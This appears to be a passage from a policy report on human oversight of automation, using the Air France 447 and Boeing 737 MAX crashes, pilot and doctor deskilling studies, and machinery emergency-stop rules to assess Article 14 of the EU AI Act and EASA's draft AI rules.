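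The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped, after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The warning relies on angle-of-attack measurements, which the computers reject when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, and the stall had pushed the measured speed below that figure. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped.

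None of the three pilots identified the stall aloud. The recording ended at 2:14:28, which was 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### Why two qualified pilots did not recover

The aircraft was flyable when the copilots took over. The investigators simulated the period up to the stall without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have drifted slowly into a bank while its pitch and altitude hardly changed. It was not safe without someone flying it, but the task was modest. The Airbus procedure for unreliable airspeed is mainly to set a known pitch and thrust and then look up more exact values in a table.

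The crew also had some time, though nearer two minutes than the full four and a half. The investigators thought that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good grasp of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew had less than one minute to avoid the stall altogether. That was enough for a pilot who knew what to do, but the copilots spent it trying to work out what was wrong, and the investigators believe they never did. The captain was their fallback, but he took about 97 seconds to arrive and then had to diagnose a situation whose beginning he had not seen.

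Competence was the main weakness, and the crew's records would not have revealed it. All three pilots held valid licences and had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator in the preceding training season, the pilot flying only four months before the crash. But the exercise was set at low altitude, the pilots knew what was coming, and the simulator did not produce the stream of failure messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions early in their airline careers, in which they expected the warning.

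Nobody had taught the copilots to fly by hand in thin air, so it would be misleading to call this deskilling. It is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the generation that comes after the former manual operators. The rules on recent experience did not help, because they count take-offs and landings, which exercise a different skill. The left-hand copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his rating valid, since his previous A330 landing had been in early March.

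The investigators attributed the pilot's first abrupt pull on the sidestick to startle, made worse by the lack of high-altitude practice. They found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed by the rolling, or drawn to the clearer sky above, since he had wanted to climb for some time. He may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, in which case raising the nose would have made sense, although it is disastrous in a stall. He reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes, which would fit that belief.

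Coordination also broke down. The captain had not clearly said who would be in charge while he rested, but he had implicitly chosen the pilot flying, who had 2,936 flying hours to his colleague's 6,547. The more experienced copilot took the lead once things went wrong, though neither said so. His instructions to descend were right but imprecise, and he soon turned back to the failure messages. Airbus pilots cannot easily see each other's sidestick inputs. At one point the left-hand copilot took control and the other immediately took it back without announcing it. No regulation required training for a crew of two copilots whose captain was resting.

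The cockpit displays and alerts made all of this harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew received no message saying so. The display listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed without a minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of green bars that suggest how to steer, vanished and reappeared by itself, and at times the bars indicated that the nose should be raised while the stall warning was sounding. The automation therefore left the crew with poor information as well as the aircraft's motion to control.

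### The crews who kept control

The same fault had happened before. The investigators studied 13 cases of false airspeed readings in cruise on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, using data from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every crew kept control and later got the autopilot back. Altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet, apart from five descents the crews made on purpose. The longest continuous period of false readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Flight 447.

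The investigators found no sign that any of the successful crews had applied the official procedure, and four had not recognised the situation as one of unreliable airspeed. The crews held the usual cruise attitude or descended a little, which gave them more room before a stall. Those who heard a stall warning tended to dismiss it as false, which was safe only because they had not pulled the nose up.

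A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 came closer to disaster. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them to the limit of his sidestick, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing down hard. The sequence lasted four minutes. Forces ranged from nearly twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, but altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

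The 13 cases include only flights for which airlines had usable data, so they cannot give a success rate. They do suggest that many pilots could handle this takeover, and that an ordinary crew could also get it badly wrong. Airbus, the airlines and the regulators knew about the icing and had begun to deal with the probes. Air France had the first aircraft refitted on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. But they regarded the remaining risk as controlled because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path. These good outcomes had kept anyone from noticing that crews were not using the procedure. An authority that judges human oversight by outcomes alone can make the same mistake, because a good outcome does not show whether the written safeguard contributed to it.

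### What the disengagement rule covers

Aviation law regulates the moment of disconnection more precisely than Article 14 does. The American rule, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took its present form in the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006). It covers flight guidance systems, which comprise the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the flight director. When the FAA proposed the rule, it said that the rule would eliminate significant differences from European standards, and the European counterpart, CS 25.1329, closely matches it. The 2006 text applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones. Air France took delivery of the A330 in 2005, so the rule is used here only for comparison, and Airbus did not break it.

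The table sets the main requirements, as they stand in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, beside what happened.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Each pilot has quick disconnect controls for the autopilot, on the control wheel or its equivalent, and for automatic thrust, on the thrust levers | Not tested, because both systems disconnected by themselves |
| (d), (e) | Disengaging causes at most a "minor" disturbance of the flight path in normal conditions, and at most a "significant" one in rare or abnormal conditions | A roll of about 8 degrees, which the investigators linked to a gust |
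| (i) | Displays and controls minimise crew errors and confusion about the system, and indicate its current mode | The flight director changed mode several times, and the crew never called out the changes |
| (j) | A visual and audible warning, distinct from all others, follows autopilot disconnection | The pilots reacted at once |

Paragraph (n) defines a "significant" disturbance as one that may reduce safety margins and add to the crew's workload, but from which the crew can recover without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". This is a good way to write a takeover rule because it limits the difficulty of recovery to what an ordinary pilot can handle. Paragraph (l) addresses a danger like the one at Nagoya by prohibiting the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew override it by force. Nothing in Article 14 is as specific about the state of a process when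 a person takes it over.

Under this rule, the disconnection of Flight 447 was probably acceptable. The rule limits motion at handover, and the motion was mild. It also does not treat movement as a disturbance if environmental conditions explain it, so the roll caused by the gust may not count.

The rule has much less to do with what the pilots understand. Paragraph (i) comes closest, but it concerns confusion about the guidance system itself. It does not require the cockpit to explain why the autopilot disconnected, and a lost airspeed signal or a changed control law lies outside the system it covers. Paragraph (g) assumes that after a malfunction the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time", but does not address how the pilot will know which action to take. Since 2013, a separate American rule on cockpit equipment, section 25.1302, has required information to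 be clear and equipment to behave predictably enough for the crew to intervene. That rule covers the display, but the pilot's ability to use it remains a matter for training. The French investigators found that certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill has received appropriate training, but that no method existed for checking whether a training programme was appropriate.

### How well pilots keep their skills

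In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested whether hand-flying skills decay by having 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even where they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Performance on these tasks was linked to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

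For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach manually, without the flight director's guidance, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings in a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. In a 2010 simulator study, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues also found that very recent hand-flying was related to how airline pilots moved the controls.

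The findings are compatible, because an examiner may pass a long-haul pilot whose flying is measurably rougher than it used to be. Neither Haslbeck and Hoermann nor Ebbatson's group could randomly assign pilots to get more or less practice over the years, so other differences between the pilots may account for part of the gap. The cognitive result bears most directly on Flight 447, because its crew had to recognise a failed instrument. It comes from only 16 people, but it agrees with the earlier cases, in which crews flew adequately but diagnosed the problem poorly.

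In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues tested eighteen airline pilots on a stall, a wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, all of which their regular training covered. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. Training had taught them to carry out a response but had given them little practice in recognising when a response was needed.

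A regulator that relies on training certificates could ask for part of the test to be unannounced, which would cost little extra.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling from a modern AI system comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study comparing how well doctors at four Polish centres did without the software before and after it came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the software arrived and 648 without it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, the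 most common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so other explanations are possible. The review mentions seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends over time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also urged caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is a plausible alternative. The doctors also performed 734 colonoscopies with AI in the later period, raising the total from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer growths whatever equipment they have.

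A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

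The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling but does not settle the question. The study used a different outcome measure, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest decline is still possible. The software had not improved their detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. A hospital would learn more about whether its doctors could manage without such a tool by measuring their unaided detection periodically than by relying on either study.

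### Training for stalls and surprise

The French investigators recommended mandatory, regular exercises in flying by hand near and beyond the stall, including at high altitude, and said training should include surprise. They also asked regulators to review how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds and to consider a display of the angle of attack. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law. In December 2010 the European regulator, EASA, told crews who had lost their airspeed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the readings had been plausible for 30 seconds.

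Regulators then widened training rules. In the United States the main reason was another crash, that of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo in February 2009, whose captain had also pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning. A 2013 FAA rule required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, manual flight without reliable airspeed, and recovery from upsets (unintended extreme attitudes or speeds), with compliance due in March 2019. EASA added upset training to airlines' regular programmes from 2016, and from December 2019 it required new airline pilots to take a course with at least three hours in a real aeroplane. Older stall exercises had rewarded pilots for losing as little height as possible, but under the newer guidance pilots are taught to lower the nose first and accept the loss of height.

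Regulators have been less strict about everyday hand-flying. In a January 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable, but the alert was only advisory and set no minimum amount of hand-flying.

The evidence that upset training works is encouraging but limited. In a NASA-sponsored study of 2002, Valerie Gawron tested 40 recently hired airline pilots, in five groups of eight with different combinations of upset training and aerobatic experience. All 40 recovered from a wind-shear upset, but their recovery from stalls caused by icing was inadequate, and few knew how to use a bank to lower a nose that was too high. Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported in 2017 that airline pilots in a simulator followed the taught stall recovery less well when the stall surprised them. In 2018 the same group reported that pilots who had practised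 with varied, unannounced problems coped better with a new surprise than pilots whose practice had been predictable.

These experiments give stronger support for training with surprises than for training in the manoeuvre alone. They involved small numbers of pilots in simulators and could not establish how long the benefit would last in pilots who might meet a real stall once in a career or never.

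### The Paris appeal

Elish used Flight 447 as an example of blame falling on the nearest human, but a French appeal court has since blamed Air France and Airbus instead. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them and imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros each. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

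Much of the case concerned the pilots' competence as overseers. The Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports accusations that Air France failed to train its pilots for iced-up probes despite the risk, and that Airbus did too little to warn airlines and crews or to ensure training. A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict and said it would have been unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

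Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* contrasts the court's wide view of the causes with a civil crash report that concentrated on the pilots. That report also criticised training, displays and the handling of earlier incidents at length. The two differ partly because they had different purposes. The BEA, the French agency that wrote the report, investigates to prevent accidents, and under European law its recommendations create no presumption of blame. A criminal court must decide who is criminally responsible for the deaths, and none of the pilots survived to stand trial.

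Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such matters, so the conviction is not final. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a second full retrial was possible if that court found fault with the verdict.

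## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumed reaction times and a cut-out switch

Software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft kept pushing the nose down while the pilots worked against it, whereas on Flight 447 the automation had disconnected and left the pilots to fly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The MAX had working switches that stopped the software. A different Lion Air crew used them the day before the first crash and landed safely, but the Ethiopian crew used them and still crashed.

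### The software and the controls that stopped it

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because its engines, which were larger than the previous 737's, tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

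Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. If they have to keep pulling or pushing, they "trim" the aircraft by moving the whole stabiliser until the force on the column disappears. If the stabiliser moves too far out of position, it can overpower the elevators, so that pulling on the column no longer holds the nose up.

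The pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel interrupted MCAS and could reverse what it had done, but if the sensor reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go. A pair of cut-out switches on the control stand stopped MCAS completely by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor from all electric commands, including the pilots' own. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that on the previous 737, one of the two cut-out switches had disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so stopping MCAS completely also removed the pilots' quickest way of undoing what it had done.

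### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a left sensor that a mechanic had just replaced. The new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of NTSB recommendations from September 2019, describes the flight using the preliminary accident reports. The captain's control column shook throughout, the usual warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the copilot's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and the same thing happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cut-out and then back, and the problem returned almost at once. He moved them to cut-out again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

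They also had help from a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit. According to a 2020 report on the MAX by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. After landing, the captain reported several alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the cut-out switches.

The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610, with the same false reading. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the crew trimmed it back, and five seconds later MCAS moved it again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, although nobody had told them that it would. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew used electric trim against each push, but they did not fully counter the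 last few and never used the cut-out switches.

Flight 302 involved a different aircraft and a worse fault. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS acted for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, where a lower number means more nose-down, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019). The captain brought it back only to 2.4, MCAS moved it to 0.4, and the captain brought it back to 2.3. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the copilot called for the cut-out switches, and the crew moved them.

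MCAS had stopped, but the stabiliser was still well below its original position, and both pilots had to pull hard to keep the nose up. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The copilot tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working. About two and a half minutes after the cut-out, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which means the switches were no longer in the cut-out position. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground about 32 seconds after the crew's first input.

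### Four seconds

Boeing had assumed that a pilot would deal with this fault almost immediately. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, according to the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The JATR (Joint Authorities Technical Review) was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Under the guidance, a test pilot who triggers a malfunction has to wait before correcting it, to allow for the slower reaction of a pilot who did not expect it. The usual allowance is one second to recognise the problem and three seconds to react.

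The JATR observed that manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the assumed movement before the pilot responded was

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

which should have been easy to correct. On flight 302 the first movement lasted nine seconds, or about 2.4 degrees at the same rate. The calculation also covered only one movement. MCAS could act again and again, so any part of a movement that the pilots left uncorrected added to the next one, and even a crew who responded within four seconds each time could gradually fall behind.

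The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Several FAA studies had found that private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues had also found much longer times among airline pilots, even for events they expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do. The guidance acknowledged that recognition time varies with the failure, but manufacturers had to justify their figure only if they assumed less than one second, so they could use the standard figure without testing whether it was realistic.

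Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond than assumed. The House committee obtained internal records of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, which the rules did not require them to do.

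This was a single test, run four years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The Boeing document that the committee cited also gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time, so the assumption had some basis in simulator results. But if a ten-second response could destroy the aircraft, Boeing needed to know how often ordinary crews would take that long, which it could not learn from a typical time.

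### How the assumption entered the safety assessment

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each system and ranks the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The ranking determines how reliable the system must be and what crew procedures and training it needs. Boeing ranked an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload and should happen only rarely. The NTSB found that this ranking depended on pilots responding in time. A generous assumption about pilots therefore lowered the reliability required of MCAS.

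Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not experience the shaking column or the disagreeing speed and altitude readings that accompanied the real fault. Boeing repeated the evaluation after changing MCAS in March 2016 and kept the same ranking.

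The four assumptions that Boeing described to the NTSB are set out below beside the three flights.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crews will readily recognise the fault and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | All three crews countered the movement at first, but none identified its source straight away |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The crew of flight 302 had to keep pulling on the column and could not trim by hand |
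| The pilot will immediately trim away the extra force | The captain of flight 302 undid only a small part of the first movement |
| Crews will follow the emergency steps they have memorised | One crew did so after several activations, one after two, and one never did |

Even the crew who landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the pilots in both accidents did not react as Boeing and the regulator had expected (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

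The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could set off, and have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It should tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should also develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write those tools into its regulations and guidance. It should set standards for displays that help crews decide what to do first when several alerts appear at once, and require such displays on airliners. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' confusion with that of the crew of Flight 447, who also had to work out one cause from a series of separate messages.

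These recommendations would also be useful outside aviation. Operators in chemical plants and hospitals rarely face a single fault on its own either, so a test that presents one alarm at a time will underestimate how long they need to respond.

### The crew stopped MCAS but could not correct the trim

The pilots' competence is hard to judge from their records. The captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his copilot more than 4,200. The captain of flight 302 had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, including 103 on the MAX, but his copilot had only 207 hours on 737s. Lion Air's pilots could not have learned about MCAS from the aircraft's manuals. The JATR found that the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS either. According to the House committee, Boeing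 employees had agreed in 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because emphasising that it was new might increase the certification and training requirements.

The time available to respond changed during each flight. The crew of flight 610 stayed in control for several minutes because each full correction returned them to the position they had started from. Each partial correction made the aircraft harder to hold and left less time to respond. A rule that set only a response time would miss this change, because no single number of seconds could describe it.

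For flight 302, the state of the aircraft mattered most. A trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The JATR warned that the force needed could become significant when pilots took longer than the assumed time to respond, especially at high speed. It also identified the sequence that left the Ethiopian crew in difficulty, in which pilots use the cut-out switches before restoring the trim and can then correct it only with the wheel. It recommended that the FAA ensure that the procedure sufficiently emphasised restoring the trim electrically first.

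The safest sequence was therefore to hold the electric trim switch until the force on the column disappeared, then cut out the motor before MCAS could start again. The cut-out switches worked well as a stop function on the flight from Denpasar, where the crew could still trim by hand. On flight 302, they left the aircraft dangerously out of trim, which the crew could correct quickly only by restoring power to the system that had caused it.

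Under a rule like Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, an inspector might have tested the switches, seen MCAS stop and approved the design. The words "in a safe state" would justify also asking whether the aircraft would be safe after a stop in any condition a fault could put it in. But the inspector would have to ask this only under the broader reading of the clause, which covers the equipment as well as the software.

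### Would better-trained crews have coped?

In comments sent to the Ethiopian authorities in March 2022, the NTSB argued that the crew of flight 302 could have recovered by managing the event properly under existing procedures (Aviation Week, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). France's BEA also thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance (AIN, *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report*, 2023). The Indonesian investigators criticised how the crew of flight 610 flew by hand, carried out checklists and communicated (Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Instructors had noted the same weaknesses in training.

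The earlier Lion Air flight supports this argument, because its crew faced the same sensor fault on the same aircraft and landed. The Ethiopian crew also had information the Lion Air crews lacked. In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to move the switches to cut-out and leave them there. The FAA also said pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The crew could also have reduced thrust, which would have made the wheel easier to turn. When they restored electric trim, a longer input would have moved the stabiliser further back.

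It is much easier to identify the right sequence after an investigation than while the column is shaking and the displays disagree. The directive said pilots could restore the trim first, but the rest of the procedure depended on that step. After the first crash, regulators required airlines to pass on written instructions but did not require formal training, Aviation Week reports. The crew who landed included a third pilot, so they are a poor test of what the usual two can do. The other two might have found the answer without him, but nobody can know.

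Dan Carey, who led the union of American Airlines pilots, told the House committee's aviation subcommittee in 2019 that it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, argued that manufacturers should not design aircraft with inherent flaws and expect pilots to compensate for them. Both were advocates as well as experts, and neither offered a comparison of crews. Boeing's safety assessment did not include a fair test, which would put ordinary crews from many airlines through the full fault, with all its alerts and no advance warning, and count how many recovered.

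The official investigations assigned responsibility differently. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the missing entry in the maintenance log and the crew's performance. Their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that avoiding any one of the nine might have prevented the accident, according to Antara's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause of the second crash. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, called it highly unusual for both the NTSB and the BEA to publish separate comments on such a report.

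The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A particular crew may have been able to recover, as it argued in 2022, even though a manufacturer was wrong to count on crews doing so, as it argued in 2019. A regulator approving a safeguard has to consider how often ordinary users will succeed in using it. On the available evidence, two of the three crews did not. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but Boeing's ranking required failures to be much rarer than two in three.

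Boeing announced that a redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots would always be able to overcome it with the control column. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator. The redesign is a stronger safeguard than the training because a single faulty sensor should no longer leave crews having to take over correctly. In its review, the FAA listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues.

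### The 2020 reform and later rules

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, directed the FAA to require, for significant design changes, a safety assessment that considers the effects on the whole aircraft and uses realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. They must also disclose the details and failure modes of any system that operates critical flight controls without a command from the crew, even if the FAA has delegated other approvals to the company's staff. A manufacturer that misrepresented a system like MCAS as a minor addition would now risk breaking the law.

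This is a better rule on response time than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act, because it names the quantity the manufacturer has to get right and requires it to show its reasoning to the regulator. Its weakness is that it doesn't define "realistic" with a number or a method of measurement. The NTSB had asked for such a method a year earlier. Nuclear plants already have one, which is to time operators as they carry out the required actions.

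Congress also addressed the confusing alerts. The Act prohibited the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Most Boeing models already had one, but the House committee found that the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that fitting it to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them. This kept the cockpits of the MAX family alike, which helps pilots who switch between versions, but left the family without such a system. In return for the exemption, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence a false stall warning, both to those versions and to MAX aircraft already in service.

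In August 2024 the FAA updated its general rules on safety assessments for airliners, largely following recommendations that a working group had made more than 20 years earlier and that the JATR had urged it to adopt. The new rules are stricter about hidden failures and combinations of failures, but they set no response time for pilots, so manufacturers must still rely on guidance and their own evidence for that. The JATR had recommended going further by requiring every manufacturer to justify the pilot recognition and reaction times it assumes for each failure, taking into account all the alerts that would accompany it.

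### Europe's proposal for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules for systems that, unlike MCAS, learn their behaviour from data. Because the AI Act reaches aircraft only through aviation law, these rules will determine much of what human oversight means in a cockpit or control tower. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments open until February 2026. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left more autonomous systems for later. It planned a second proposal to connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation, so the 2025 document does not by itself bind any airline or manufacturer.

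The human-factors part builds on a concept paper that EASA published in 2024, which sets out what an applicant should show in more detail than Article 14 does. The applicant has to explain how the person and the system divide the work, and design the interface so that the person can understand an output and act on it. It should decide when an explanation will reach the user, taking into account how urgent the situation is, because an explanation that takes ten seconds to read is of little use to a pilot who has four seconds to act. It should also assess whether the system could deskill its users, and plan training to prevent that.

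The concept paper therefore covers competence and time more directly than the AI Act. It is weaker on evidence, because an applicant could describe a reasonable division of work and a reasonable time for explanations without testing either on ordinary crews who do not know a fault is coming. Boeing also had a plausible account of what pilots would do, and its simulator tests supported that account because they left out the alerts. EASA could reduce this risk by requiring applicants to test the failure with all its effects, including the condition the aircraft is left in when the crew switches the system off.

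## Emergency stops in machinery law and at Chernobyl

The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX worked as designed but did not save flight 302. Designers of industrial machinery have dealt with similar problems for decades, and their rules on stopping are more detailed than Article 14 of the AI Act. Their usual device is the emergency stop, typically a red button on a yellow background, which a person presses to halt a machine that is injuring someone or about to.

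### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

| Category | What the stop does | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | A conveyor belt coasts to rest | Parts keep moving until friction or a brake stops them |
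| 1 | Brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts power | A robot arm brakes along its path before its motors switch off | The machine moves for a short time after the command |
| 2 | Brings the machine to rest under control and keeps the power on | A motor holds a raised load in position | A stationary machine that could still move |

Cutting the power is not always the fastest or safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time if it coasts, and a lifting machine without a brake may drop its load. Category 1 deals with both problems but needs a working control system, so category 0 is the better choice when the controls may be at fault. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, because a fault could restart a machine that still had power.

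ISO 13850 also requires that the emergency stop supplement guards and other safeguards rather than replace them. If a press closes half a second after a worker's hand enters it, a colleague who needs a full second to see the hand and hit the button will be too late. A guard that prevents the press from running while the guard is open does not depend on anyone's reaction.

### The emergency-stop clause

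EU law contains the same principle. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace an older directive, requires machines to have one or more emergency stop devices "to enable actual or impending danger to be averted". A device must "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or allow people to trigger them. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Emergency stops must also be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

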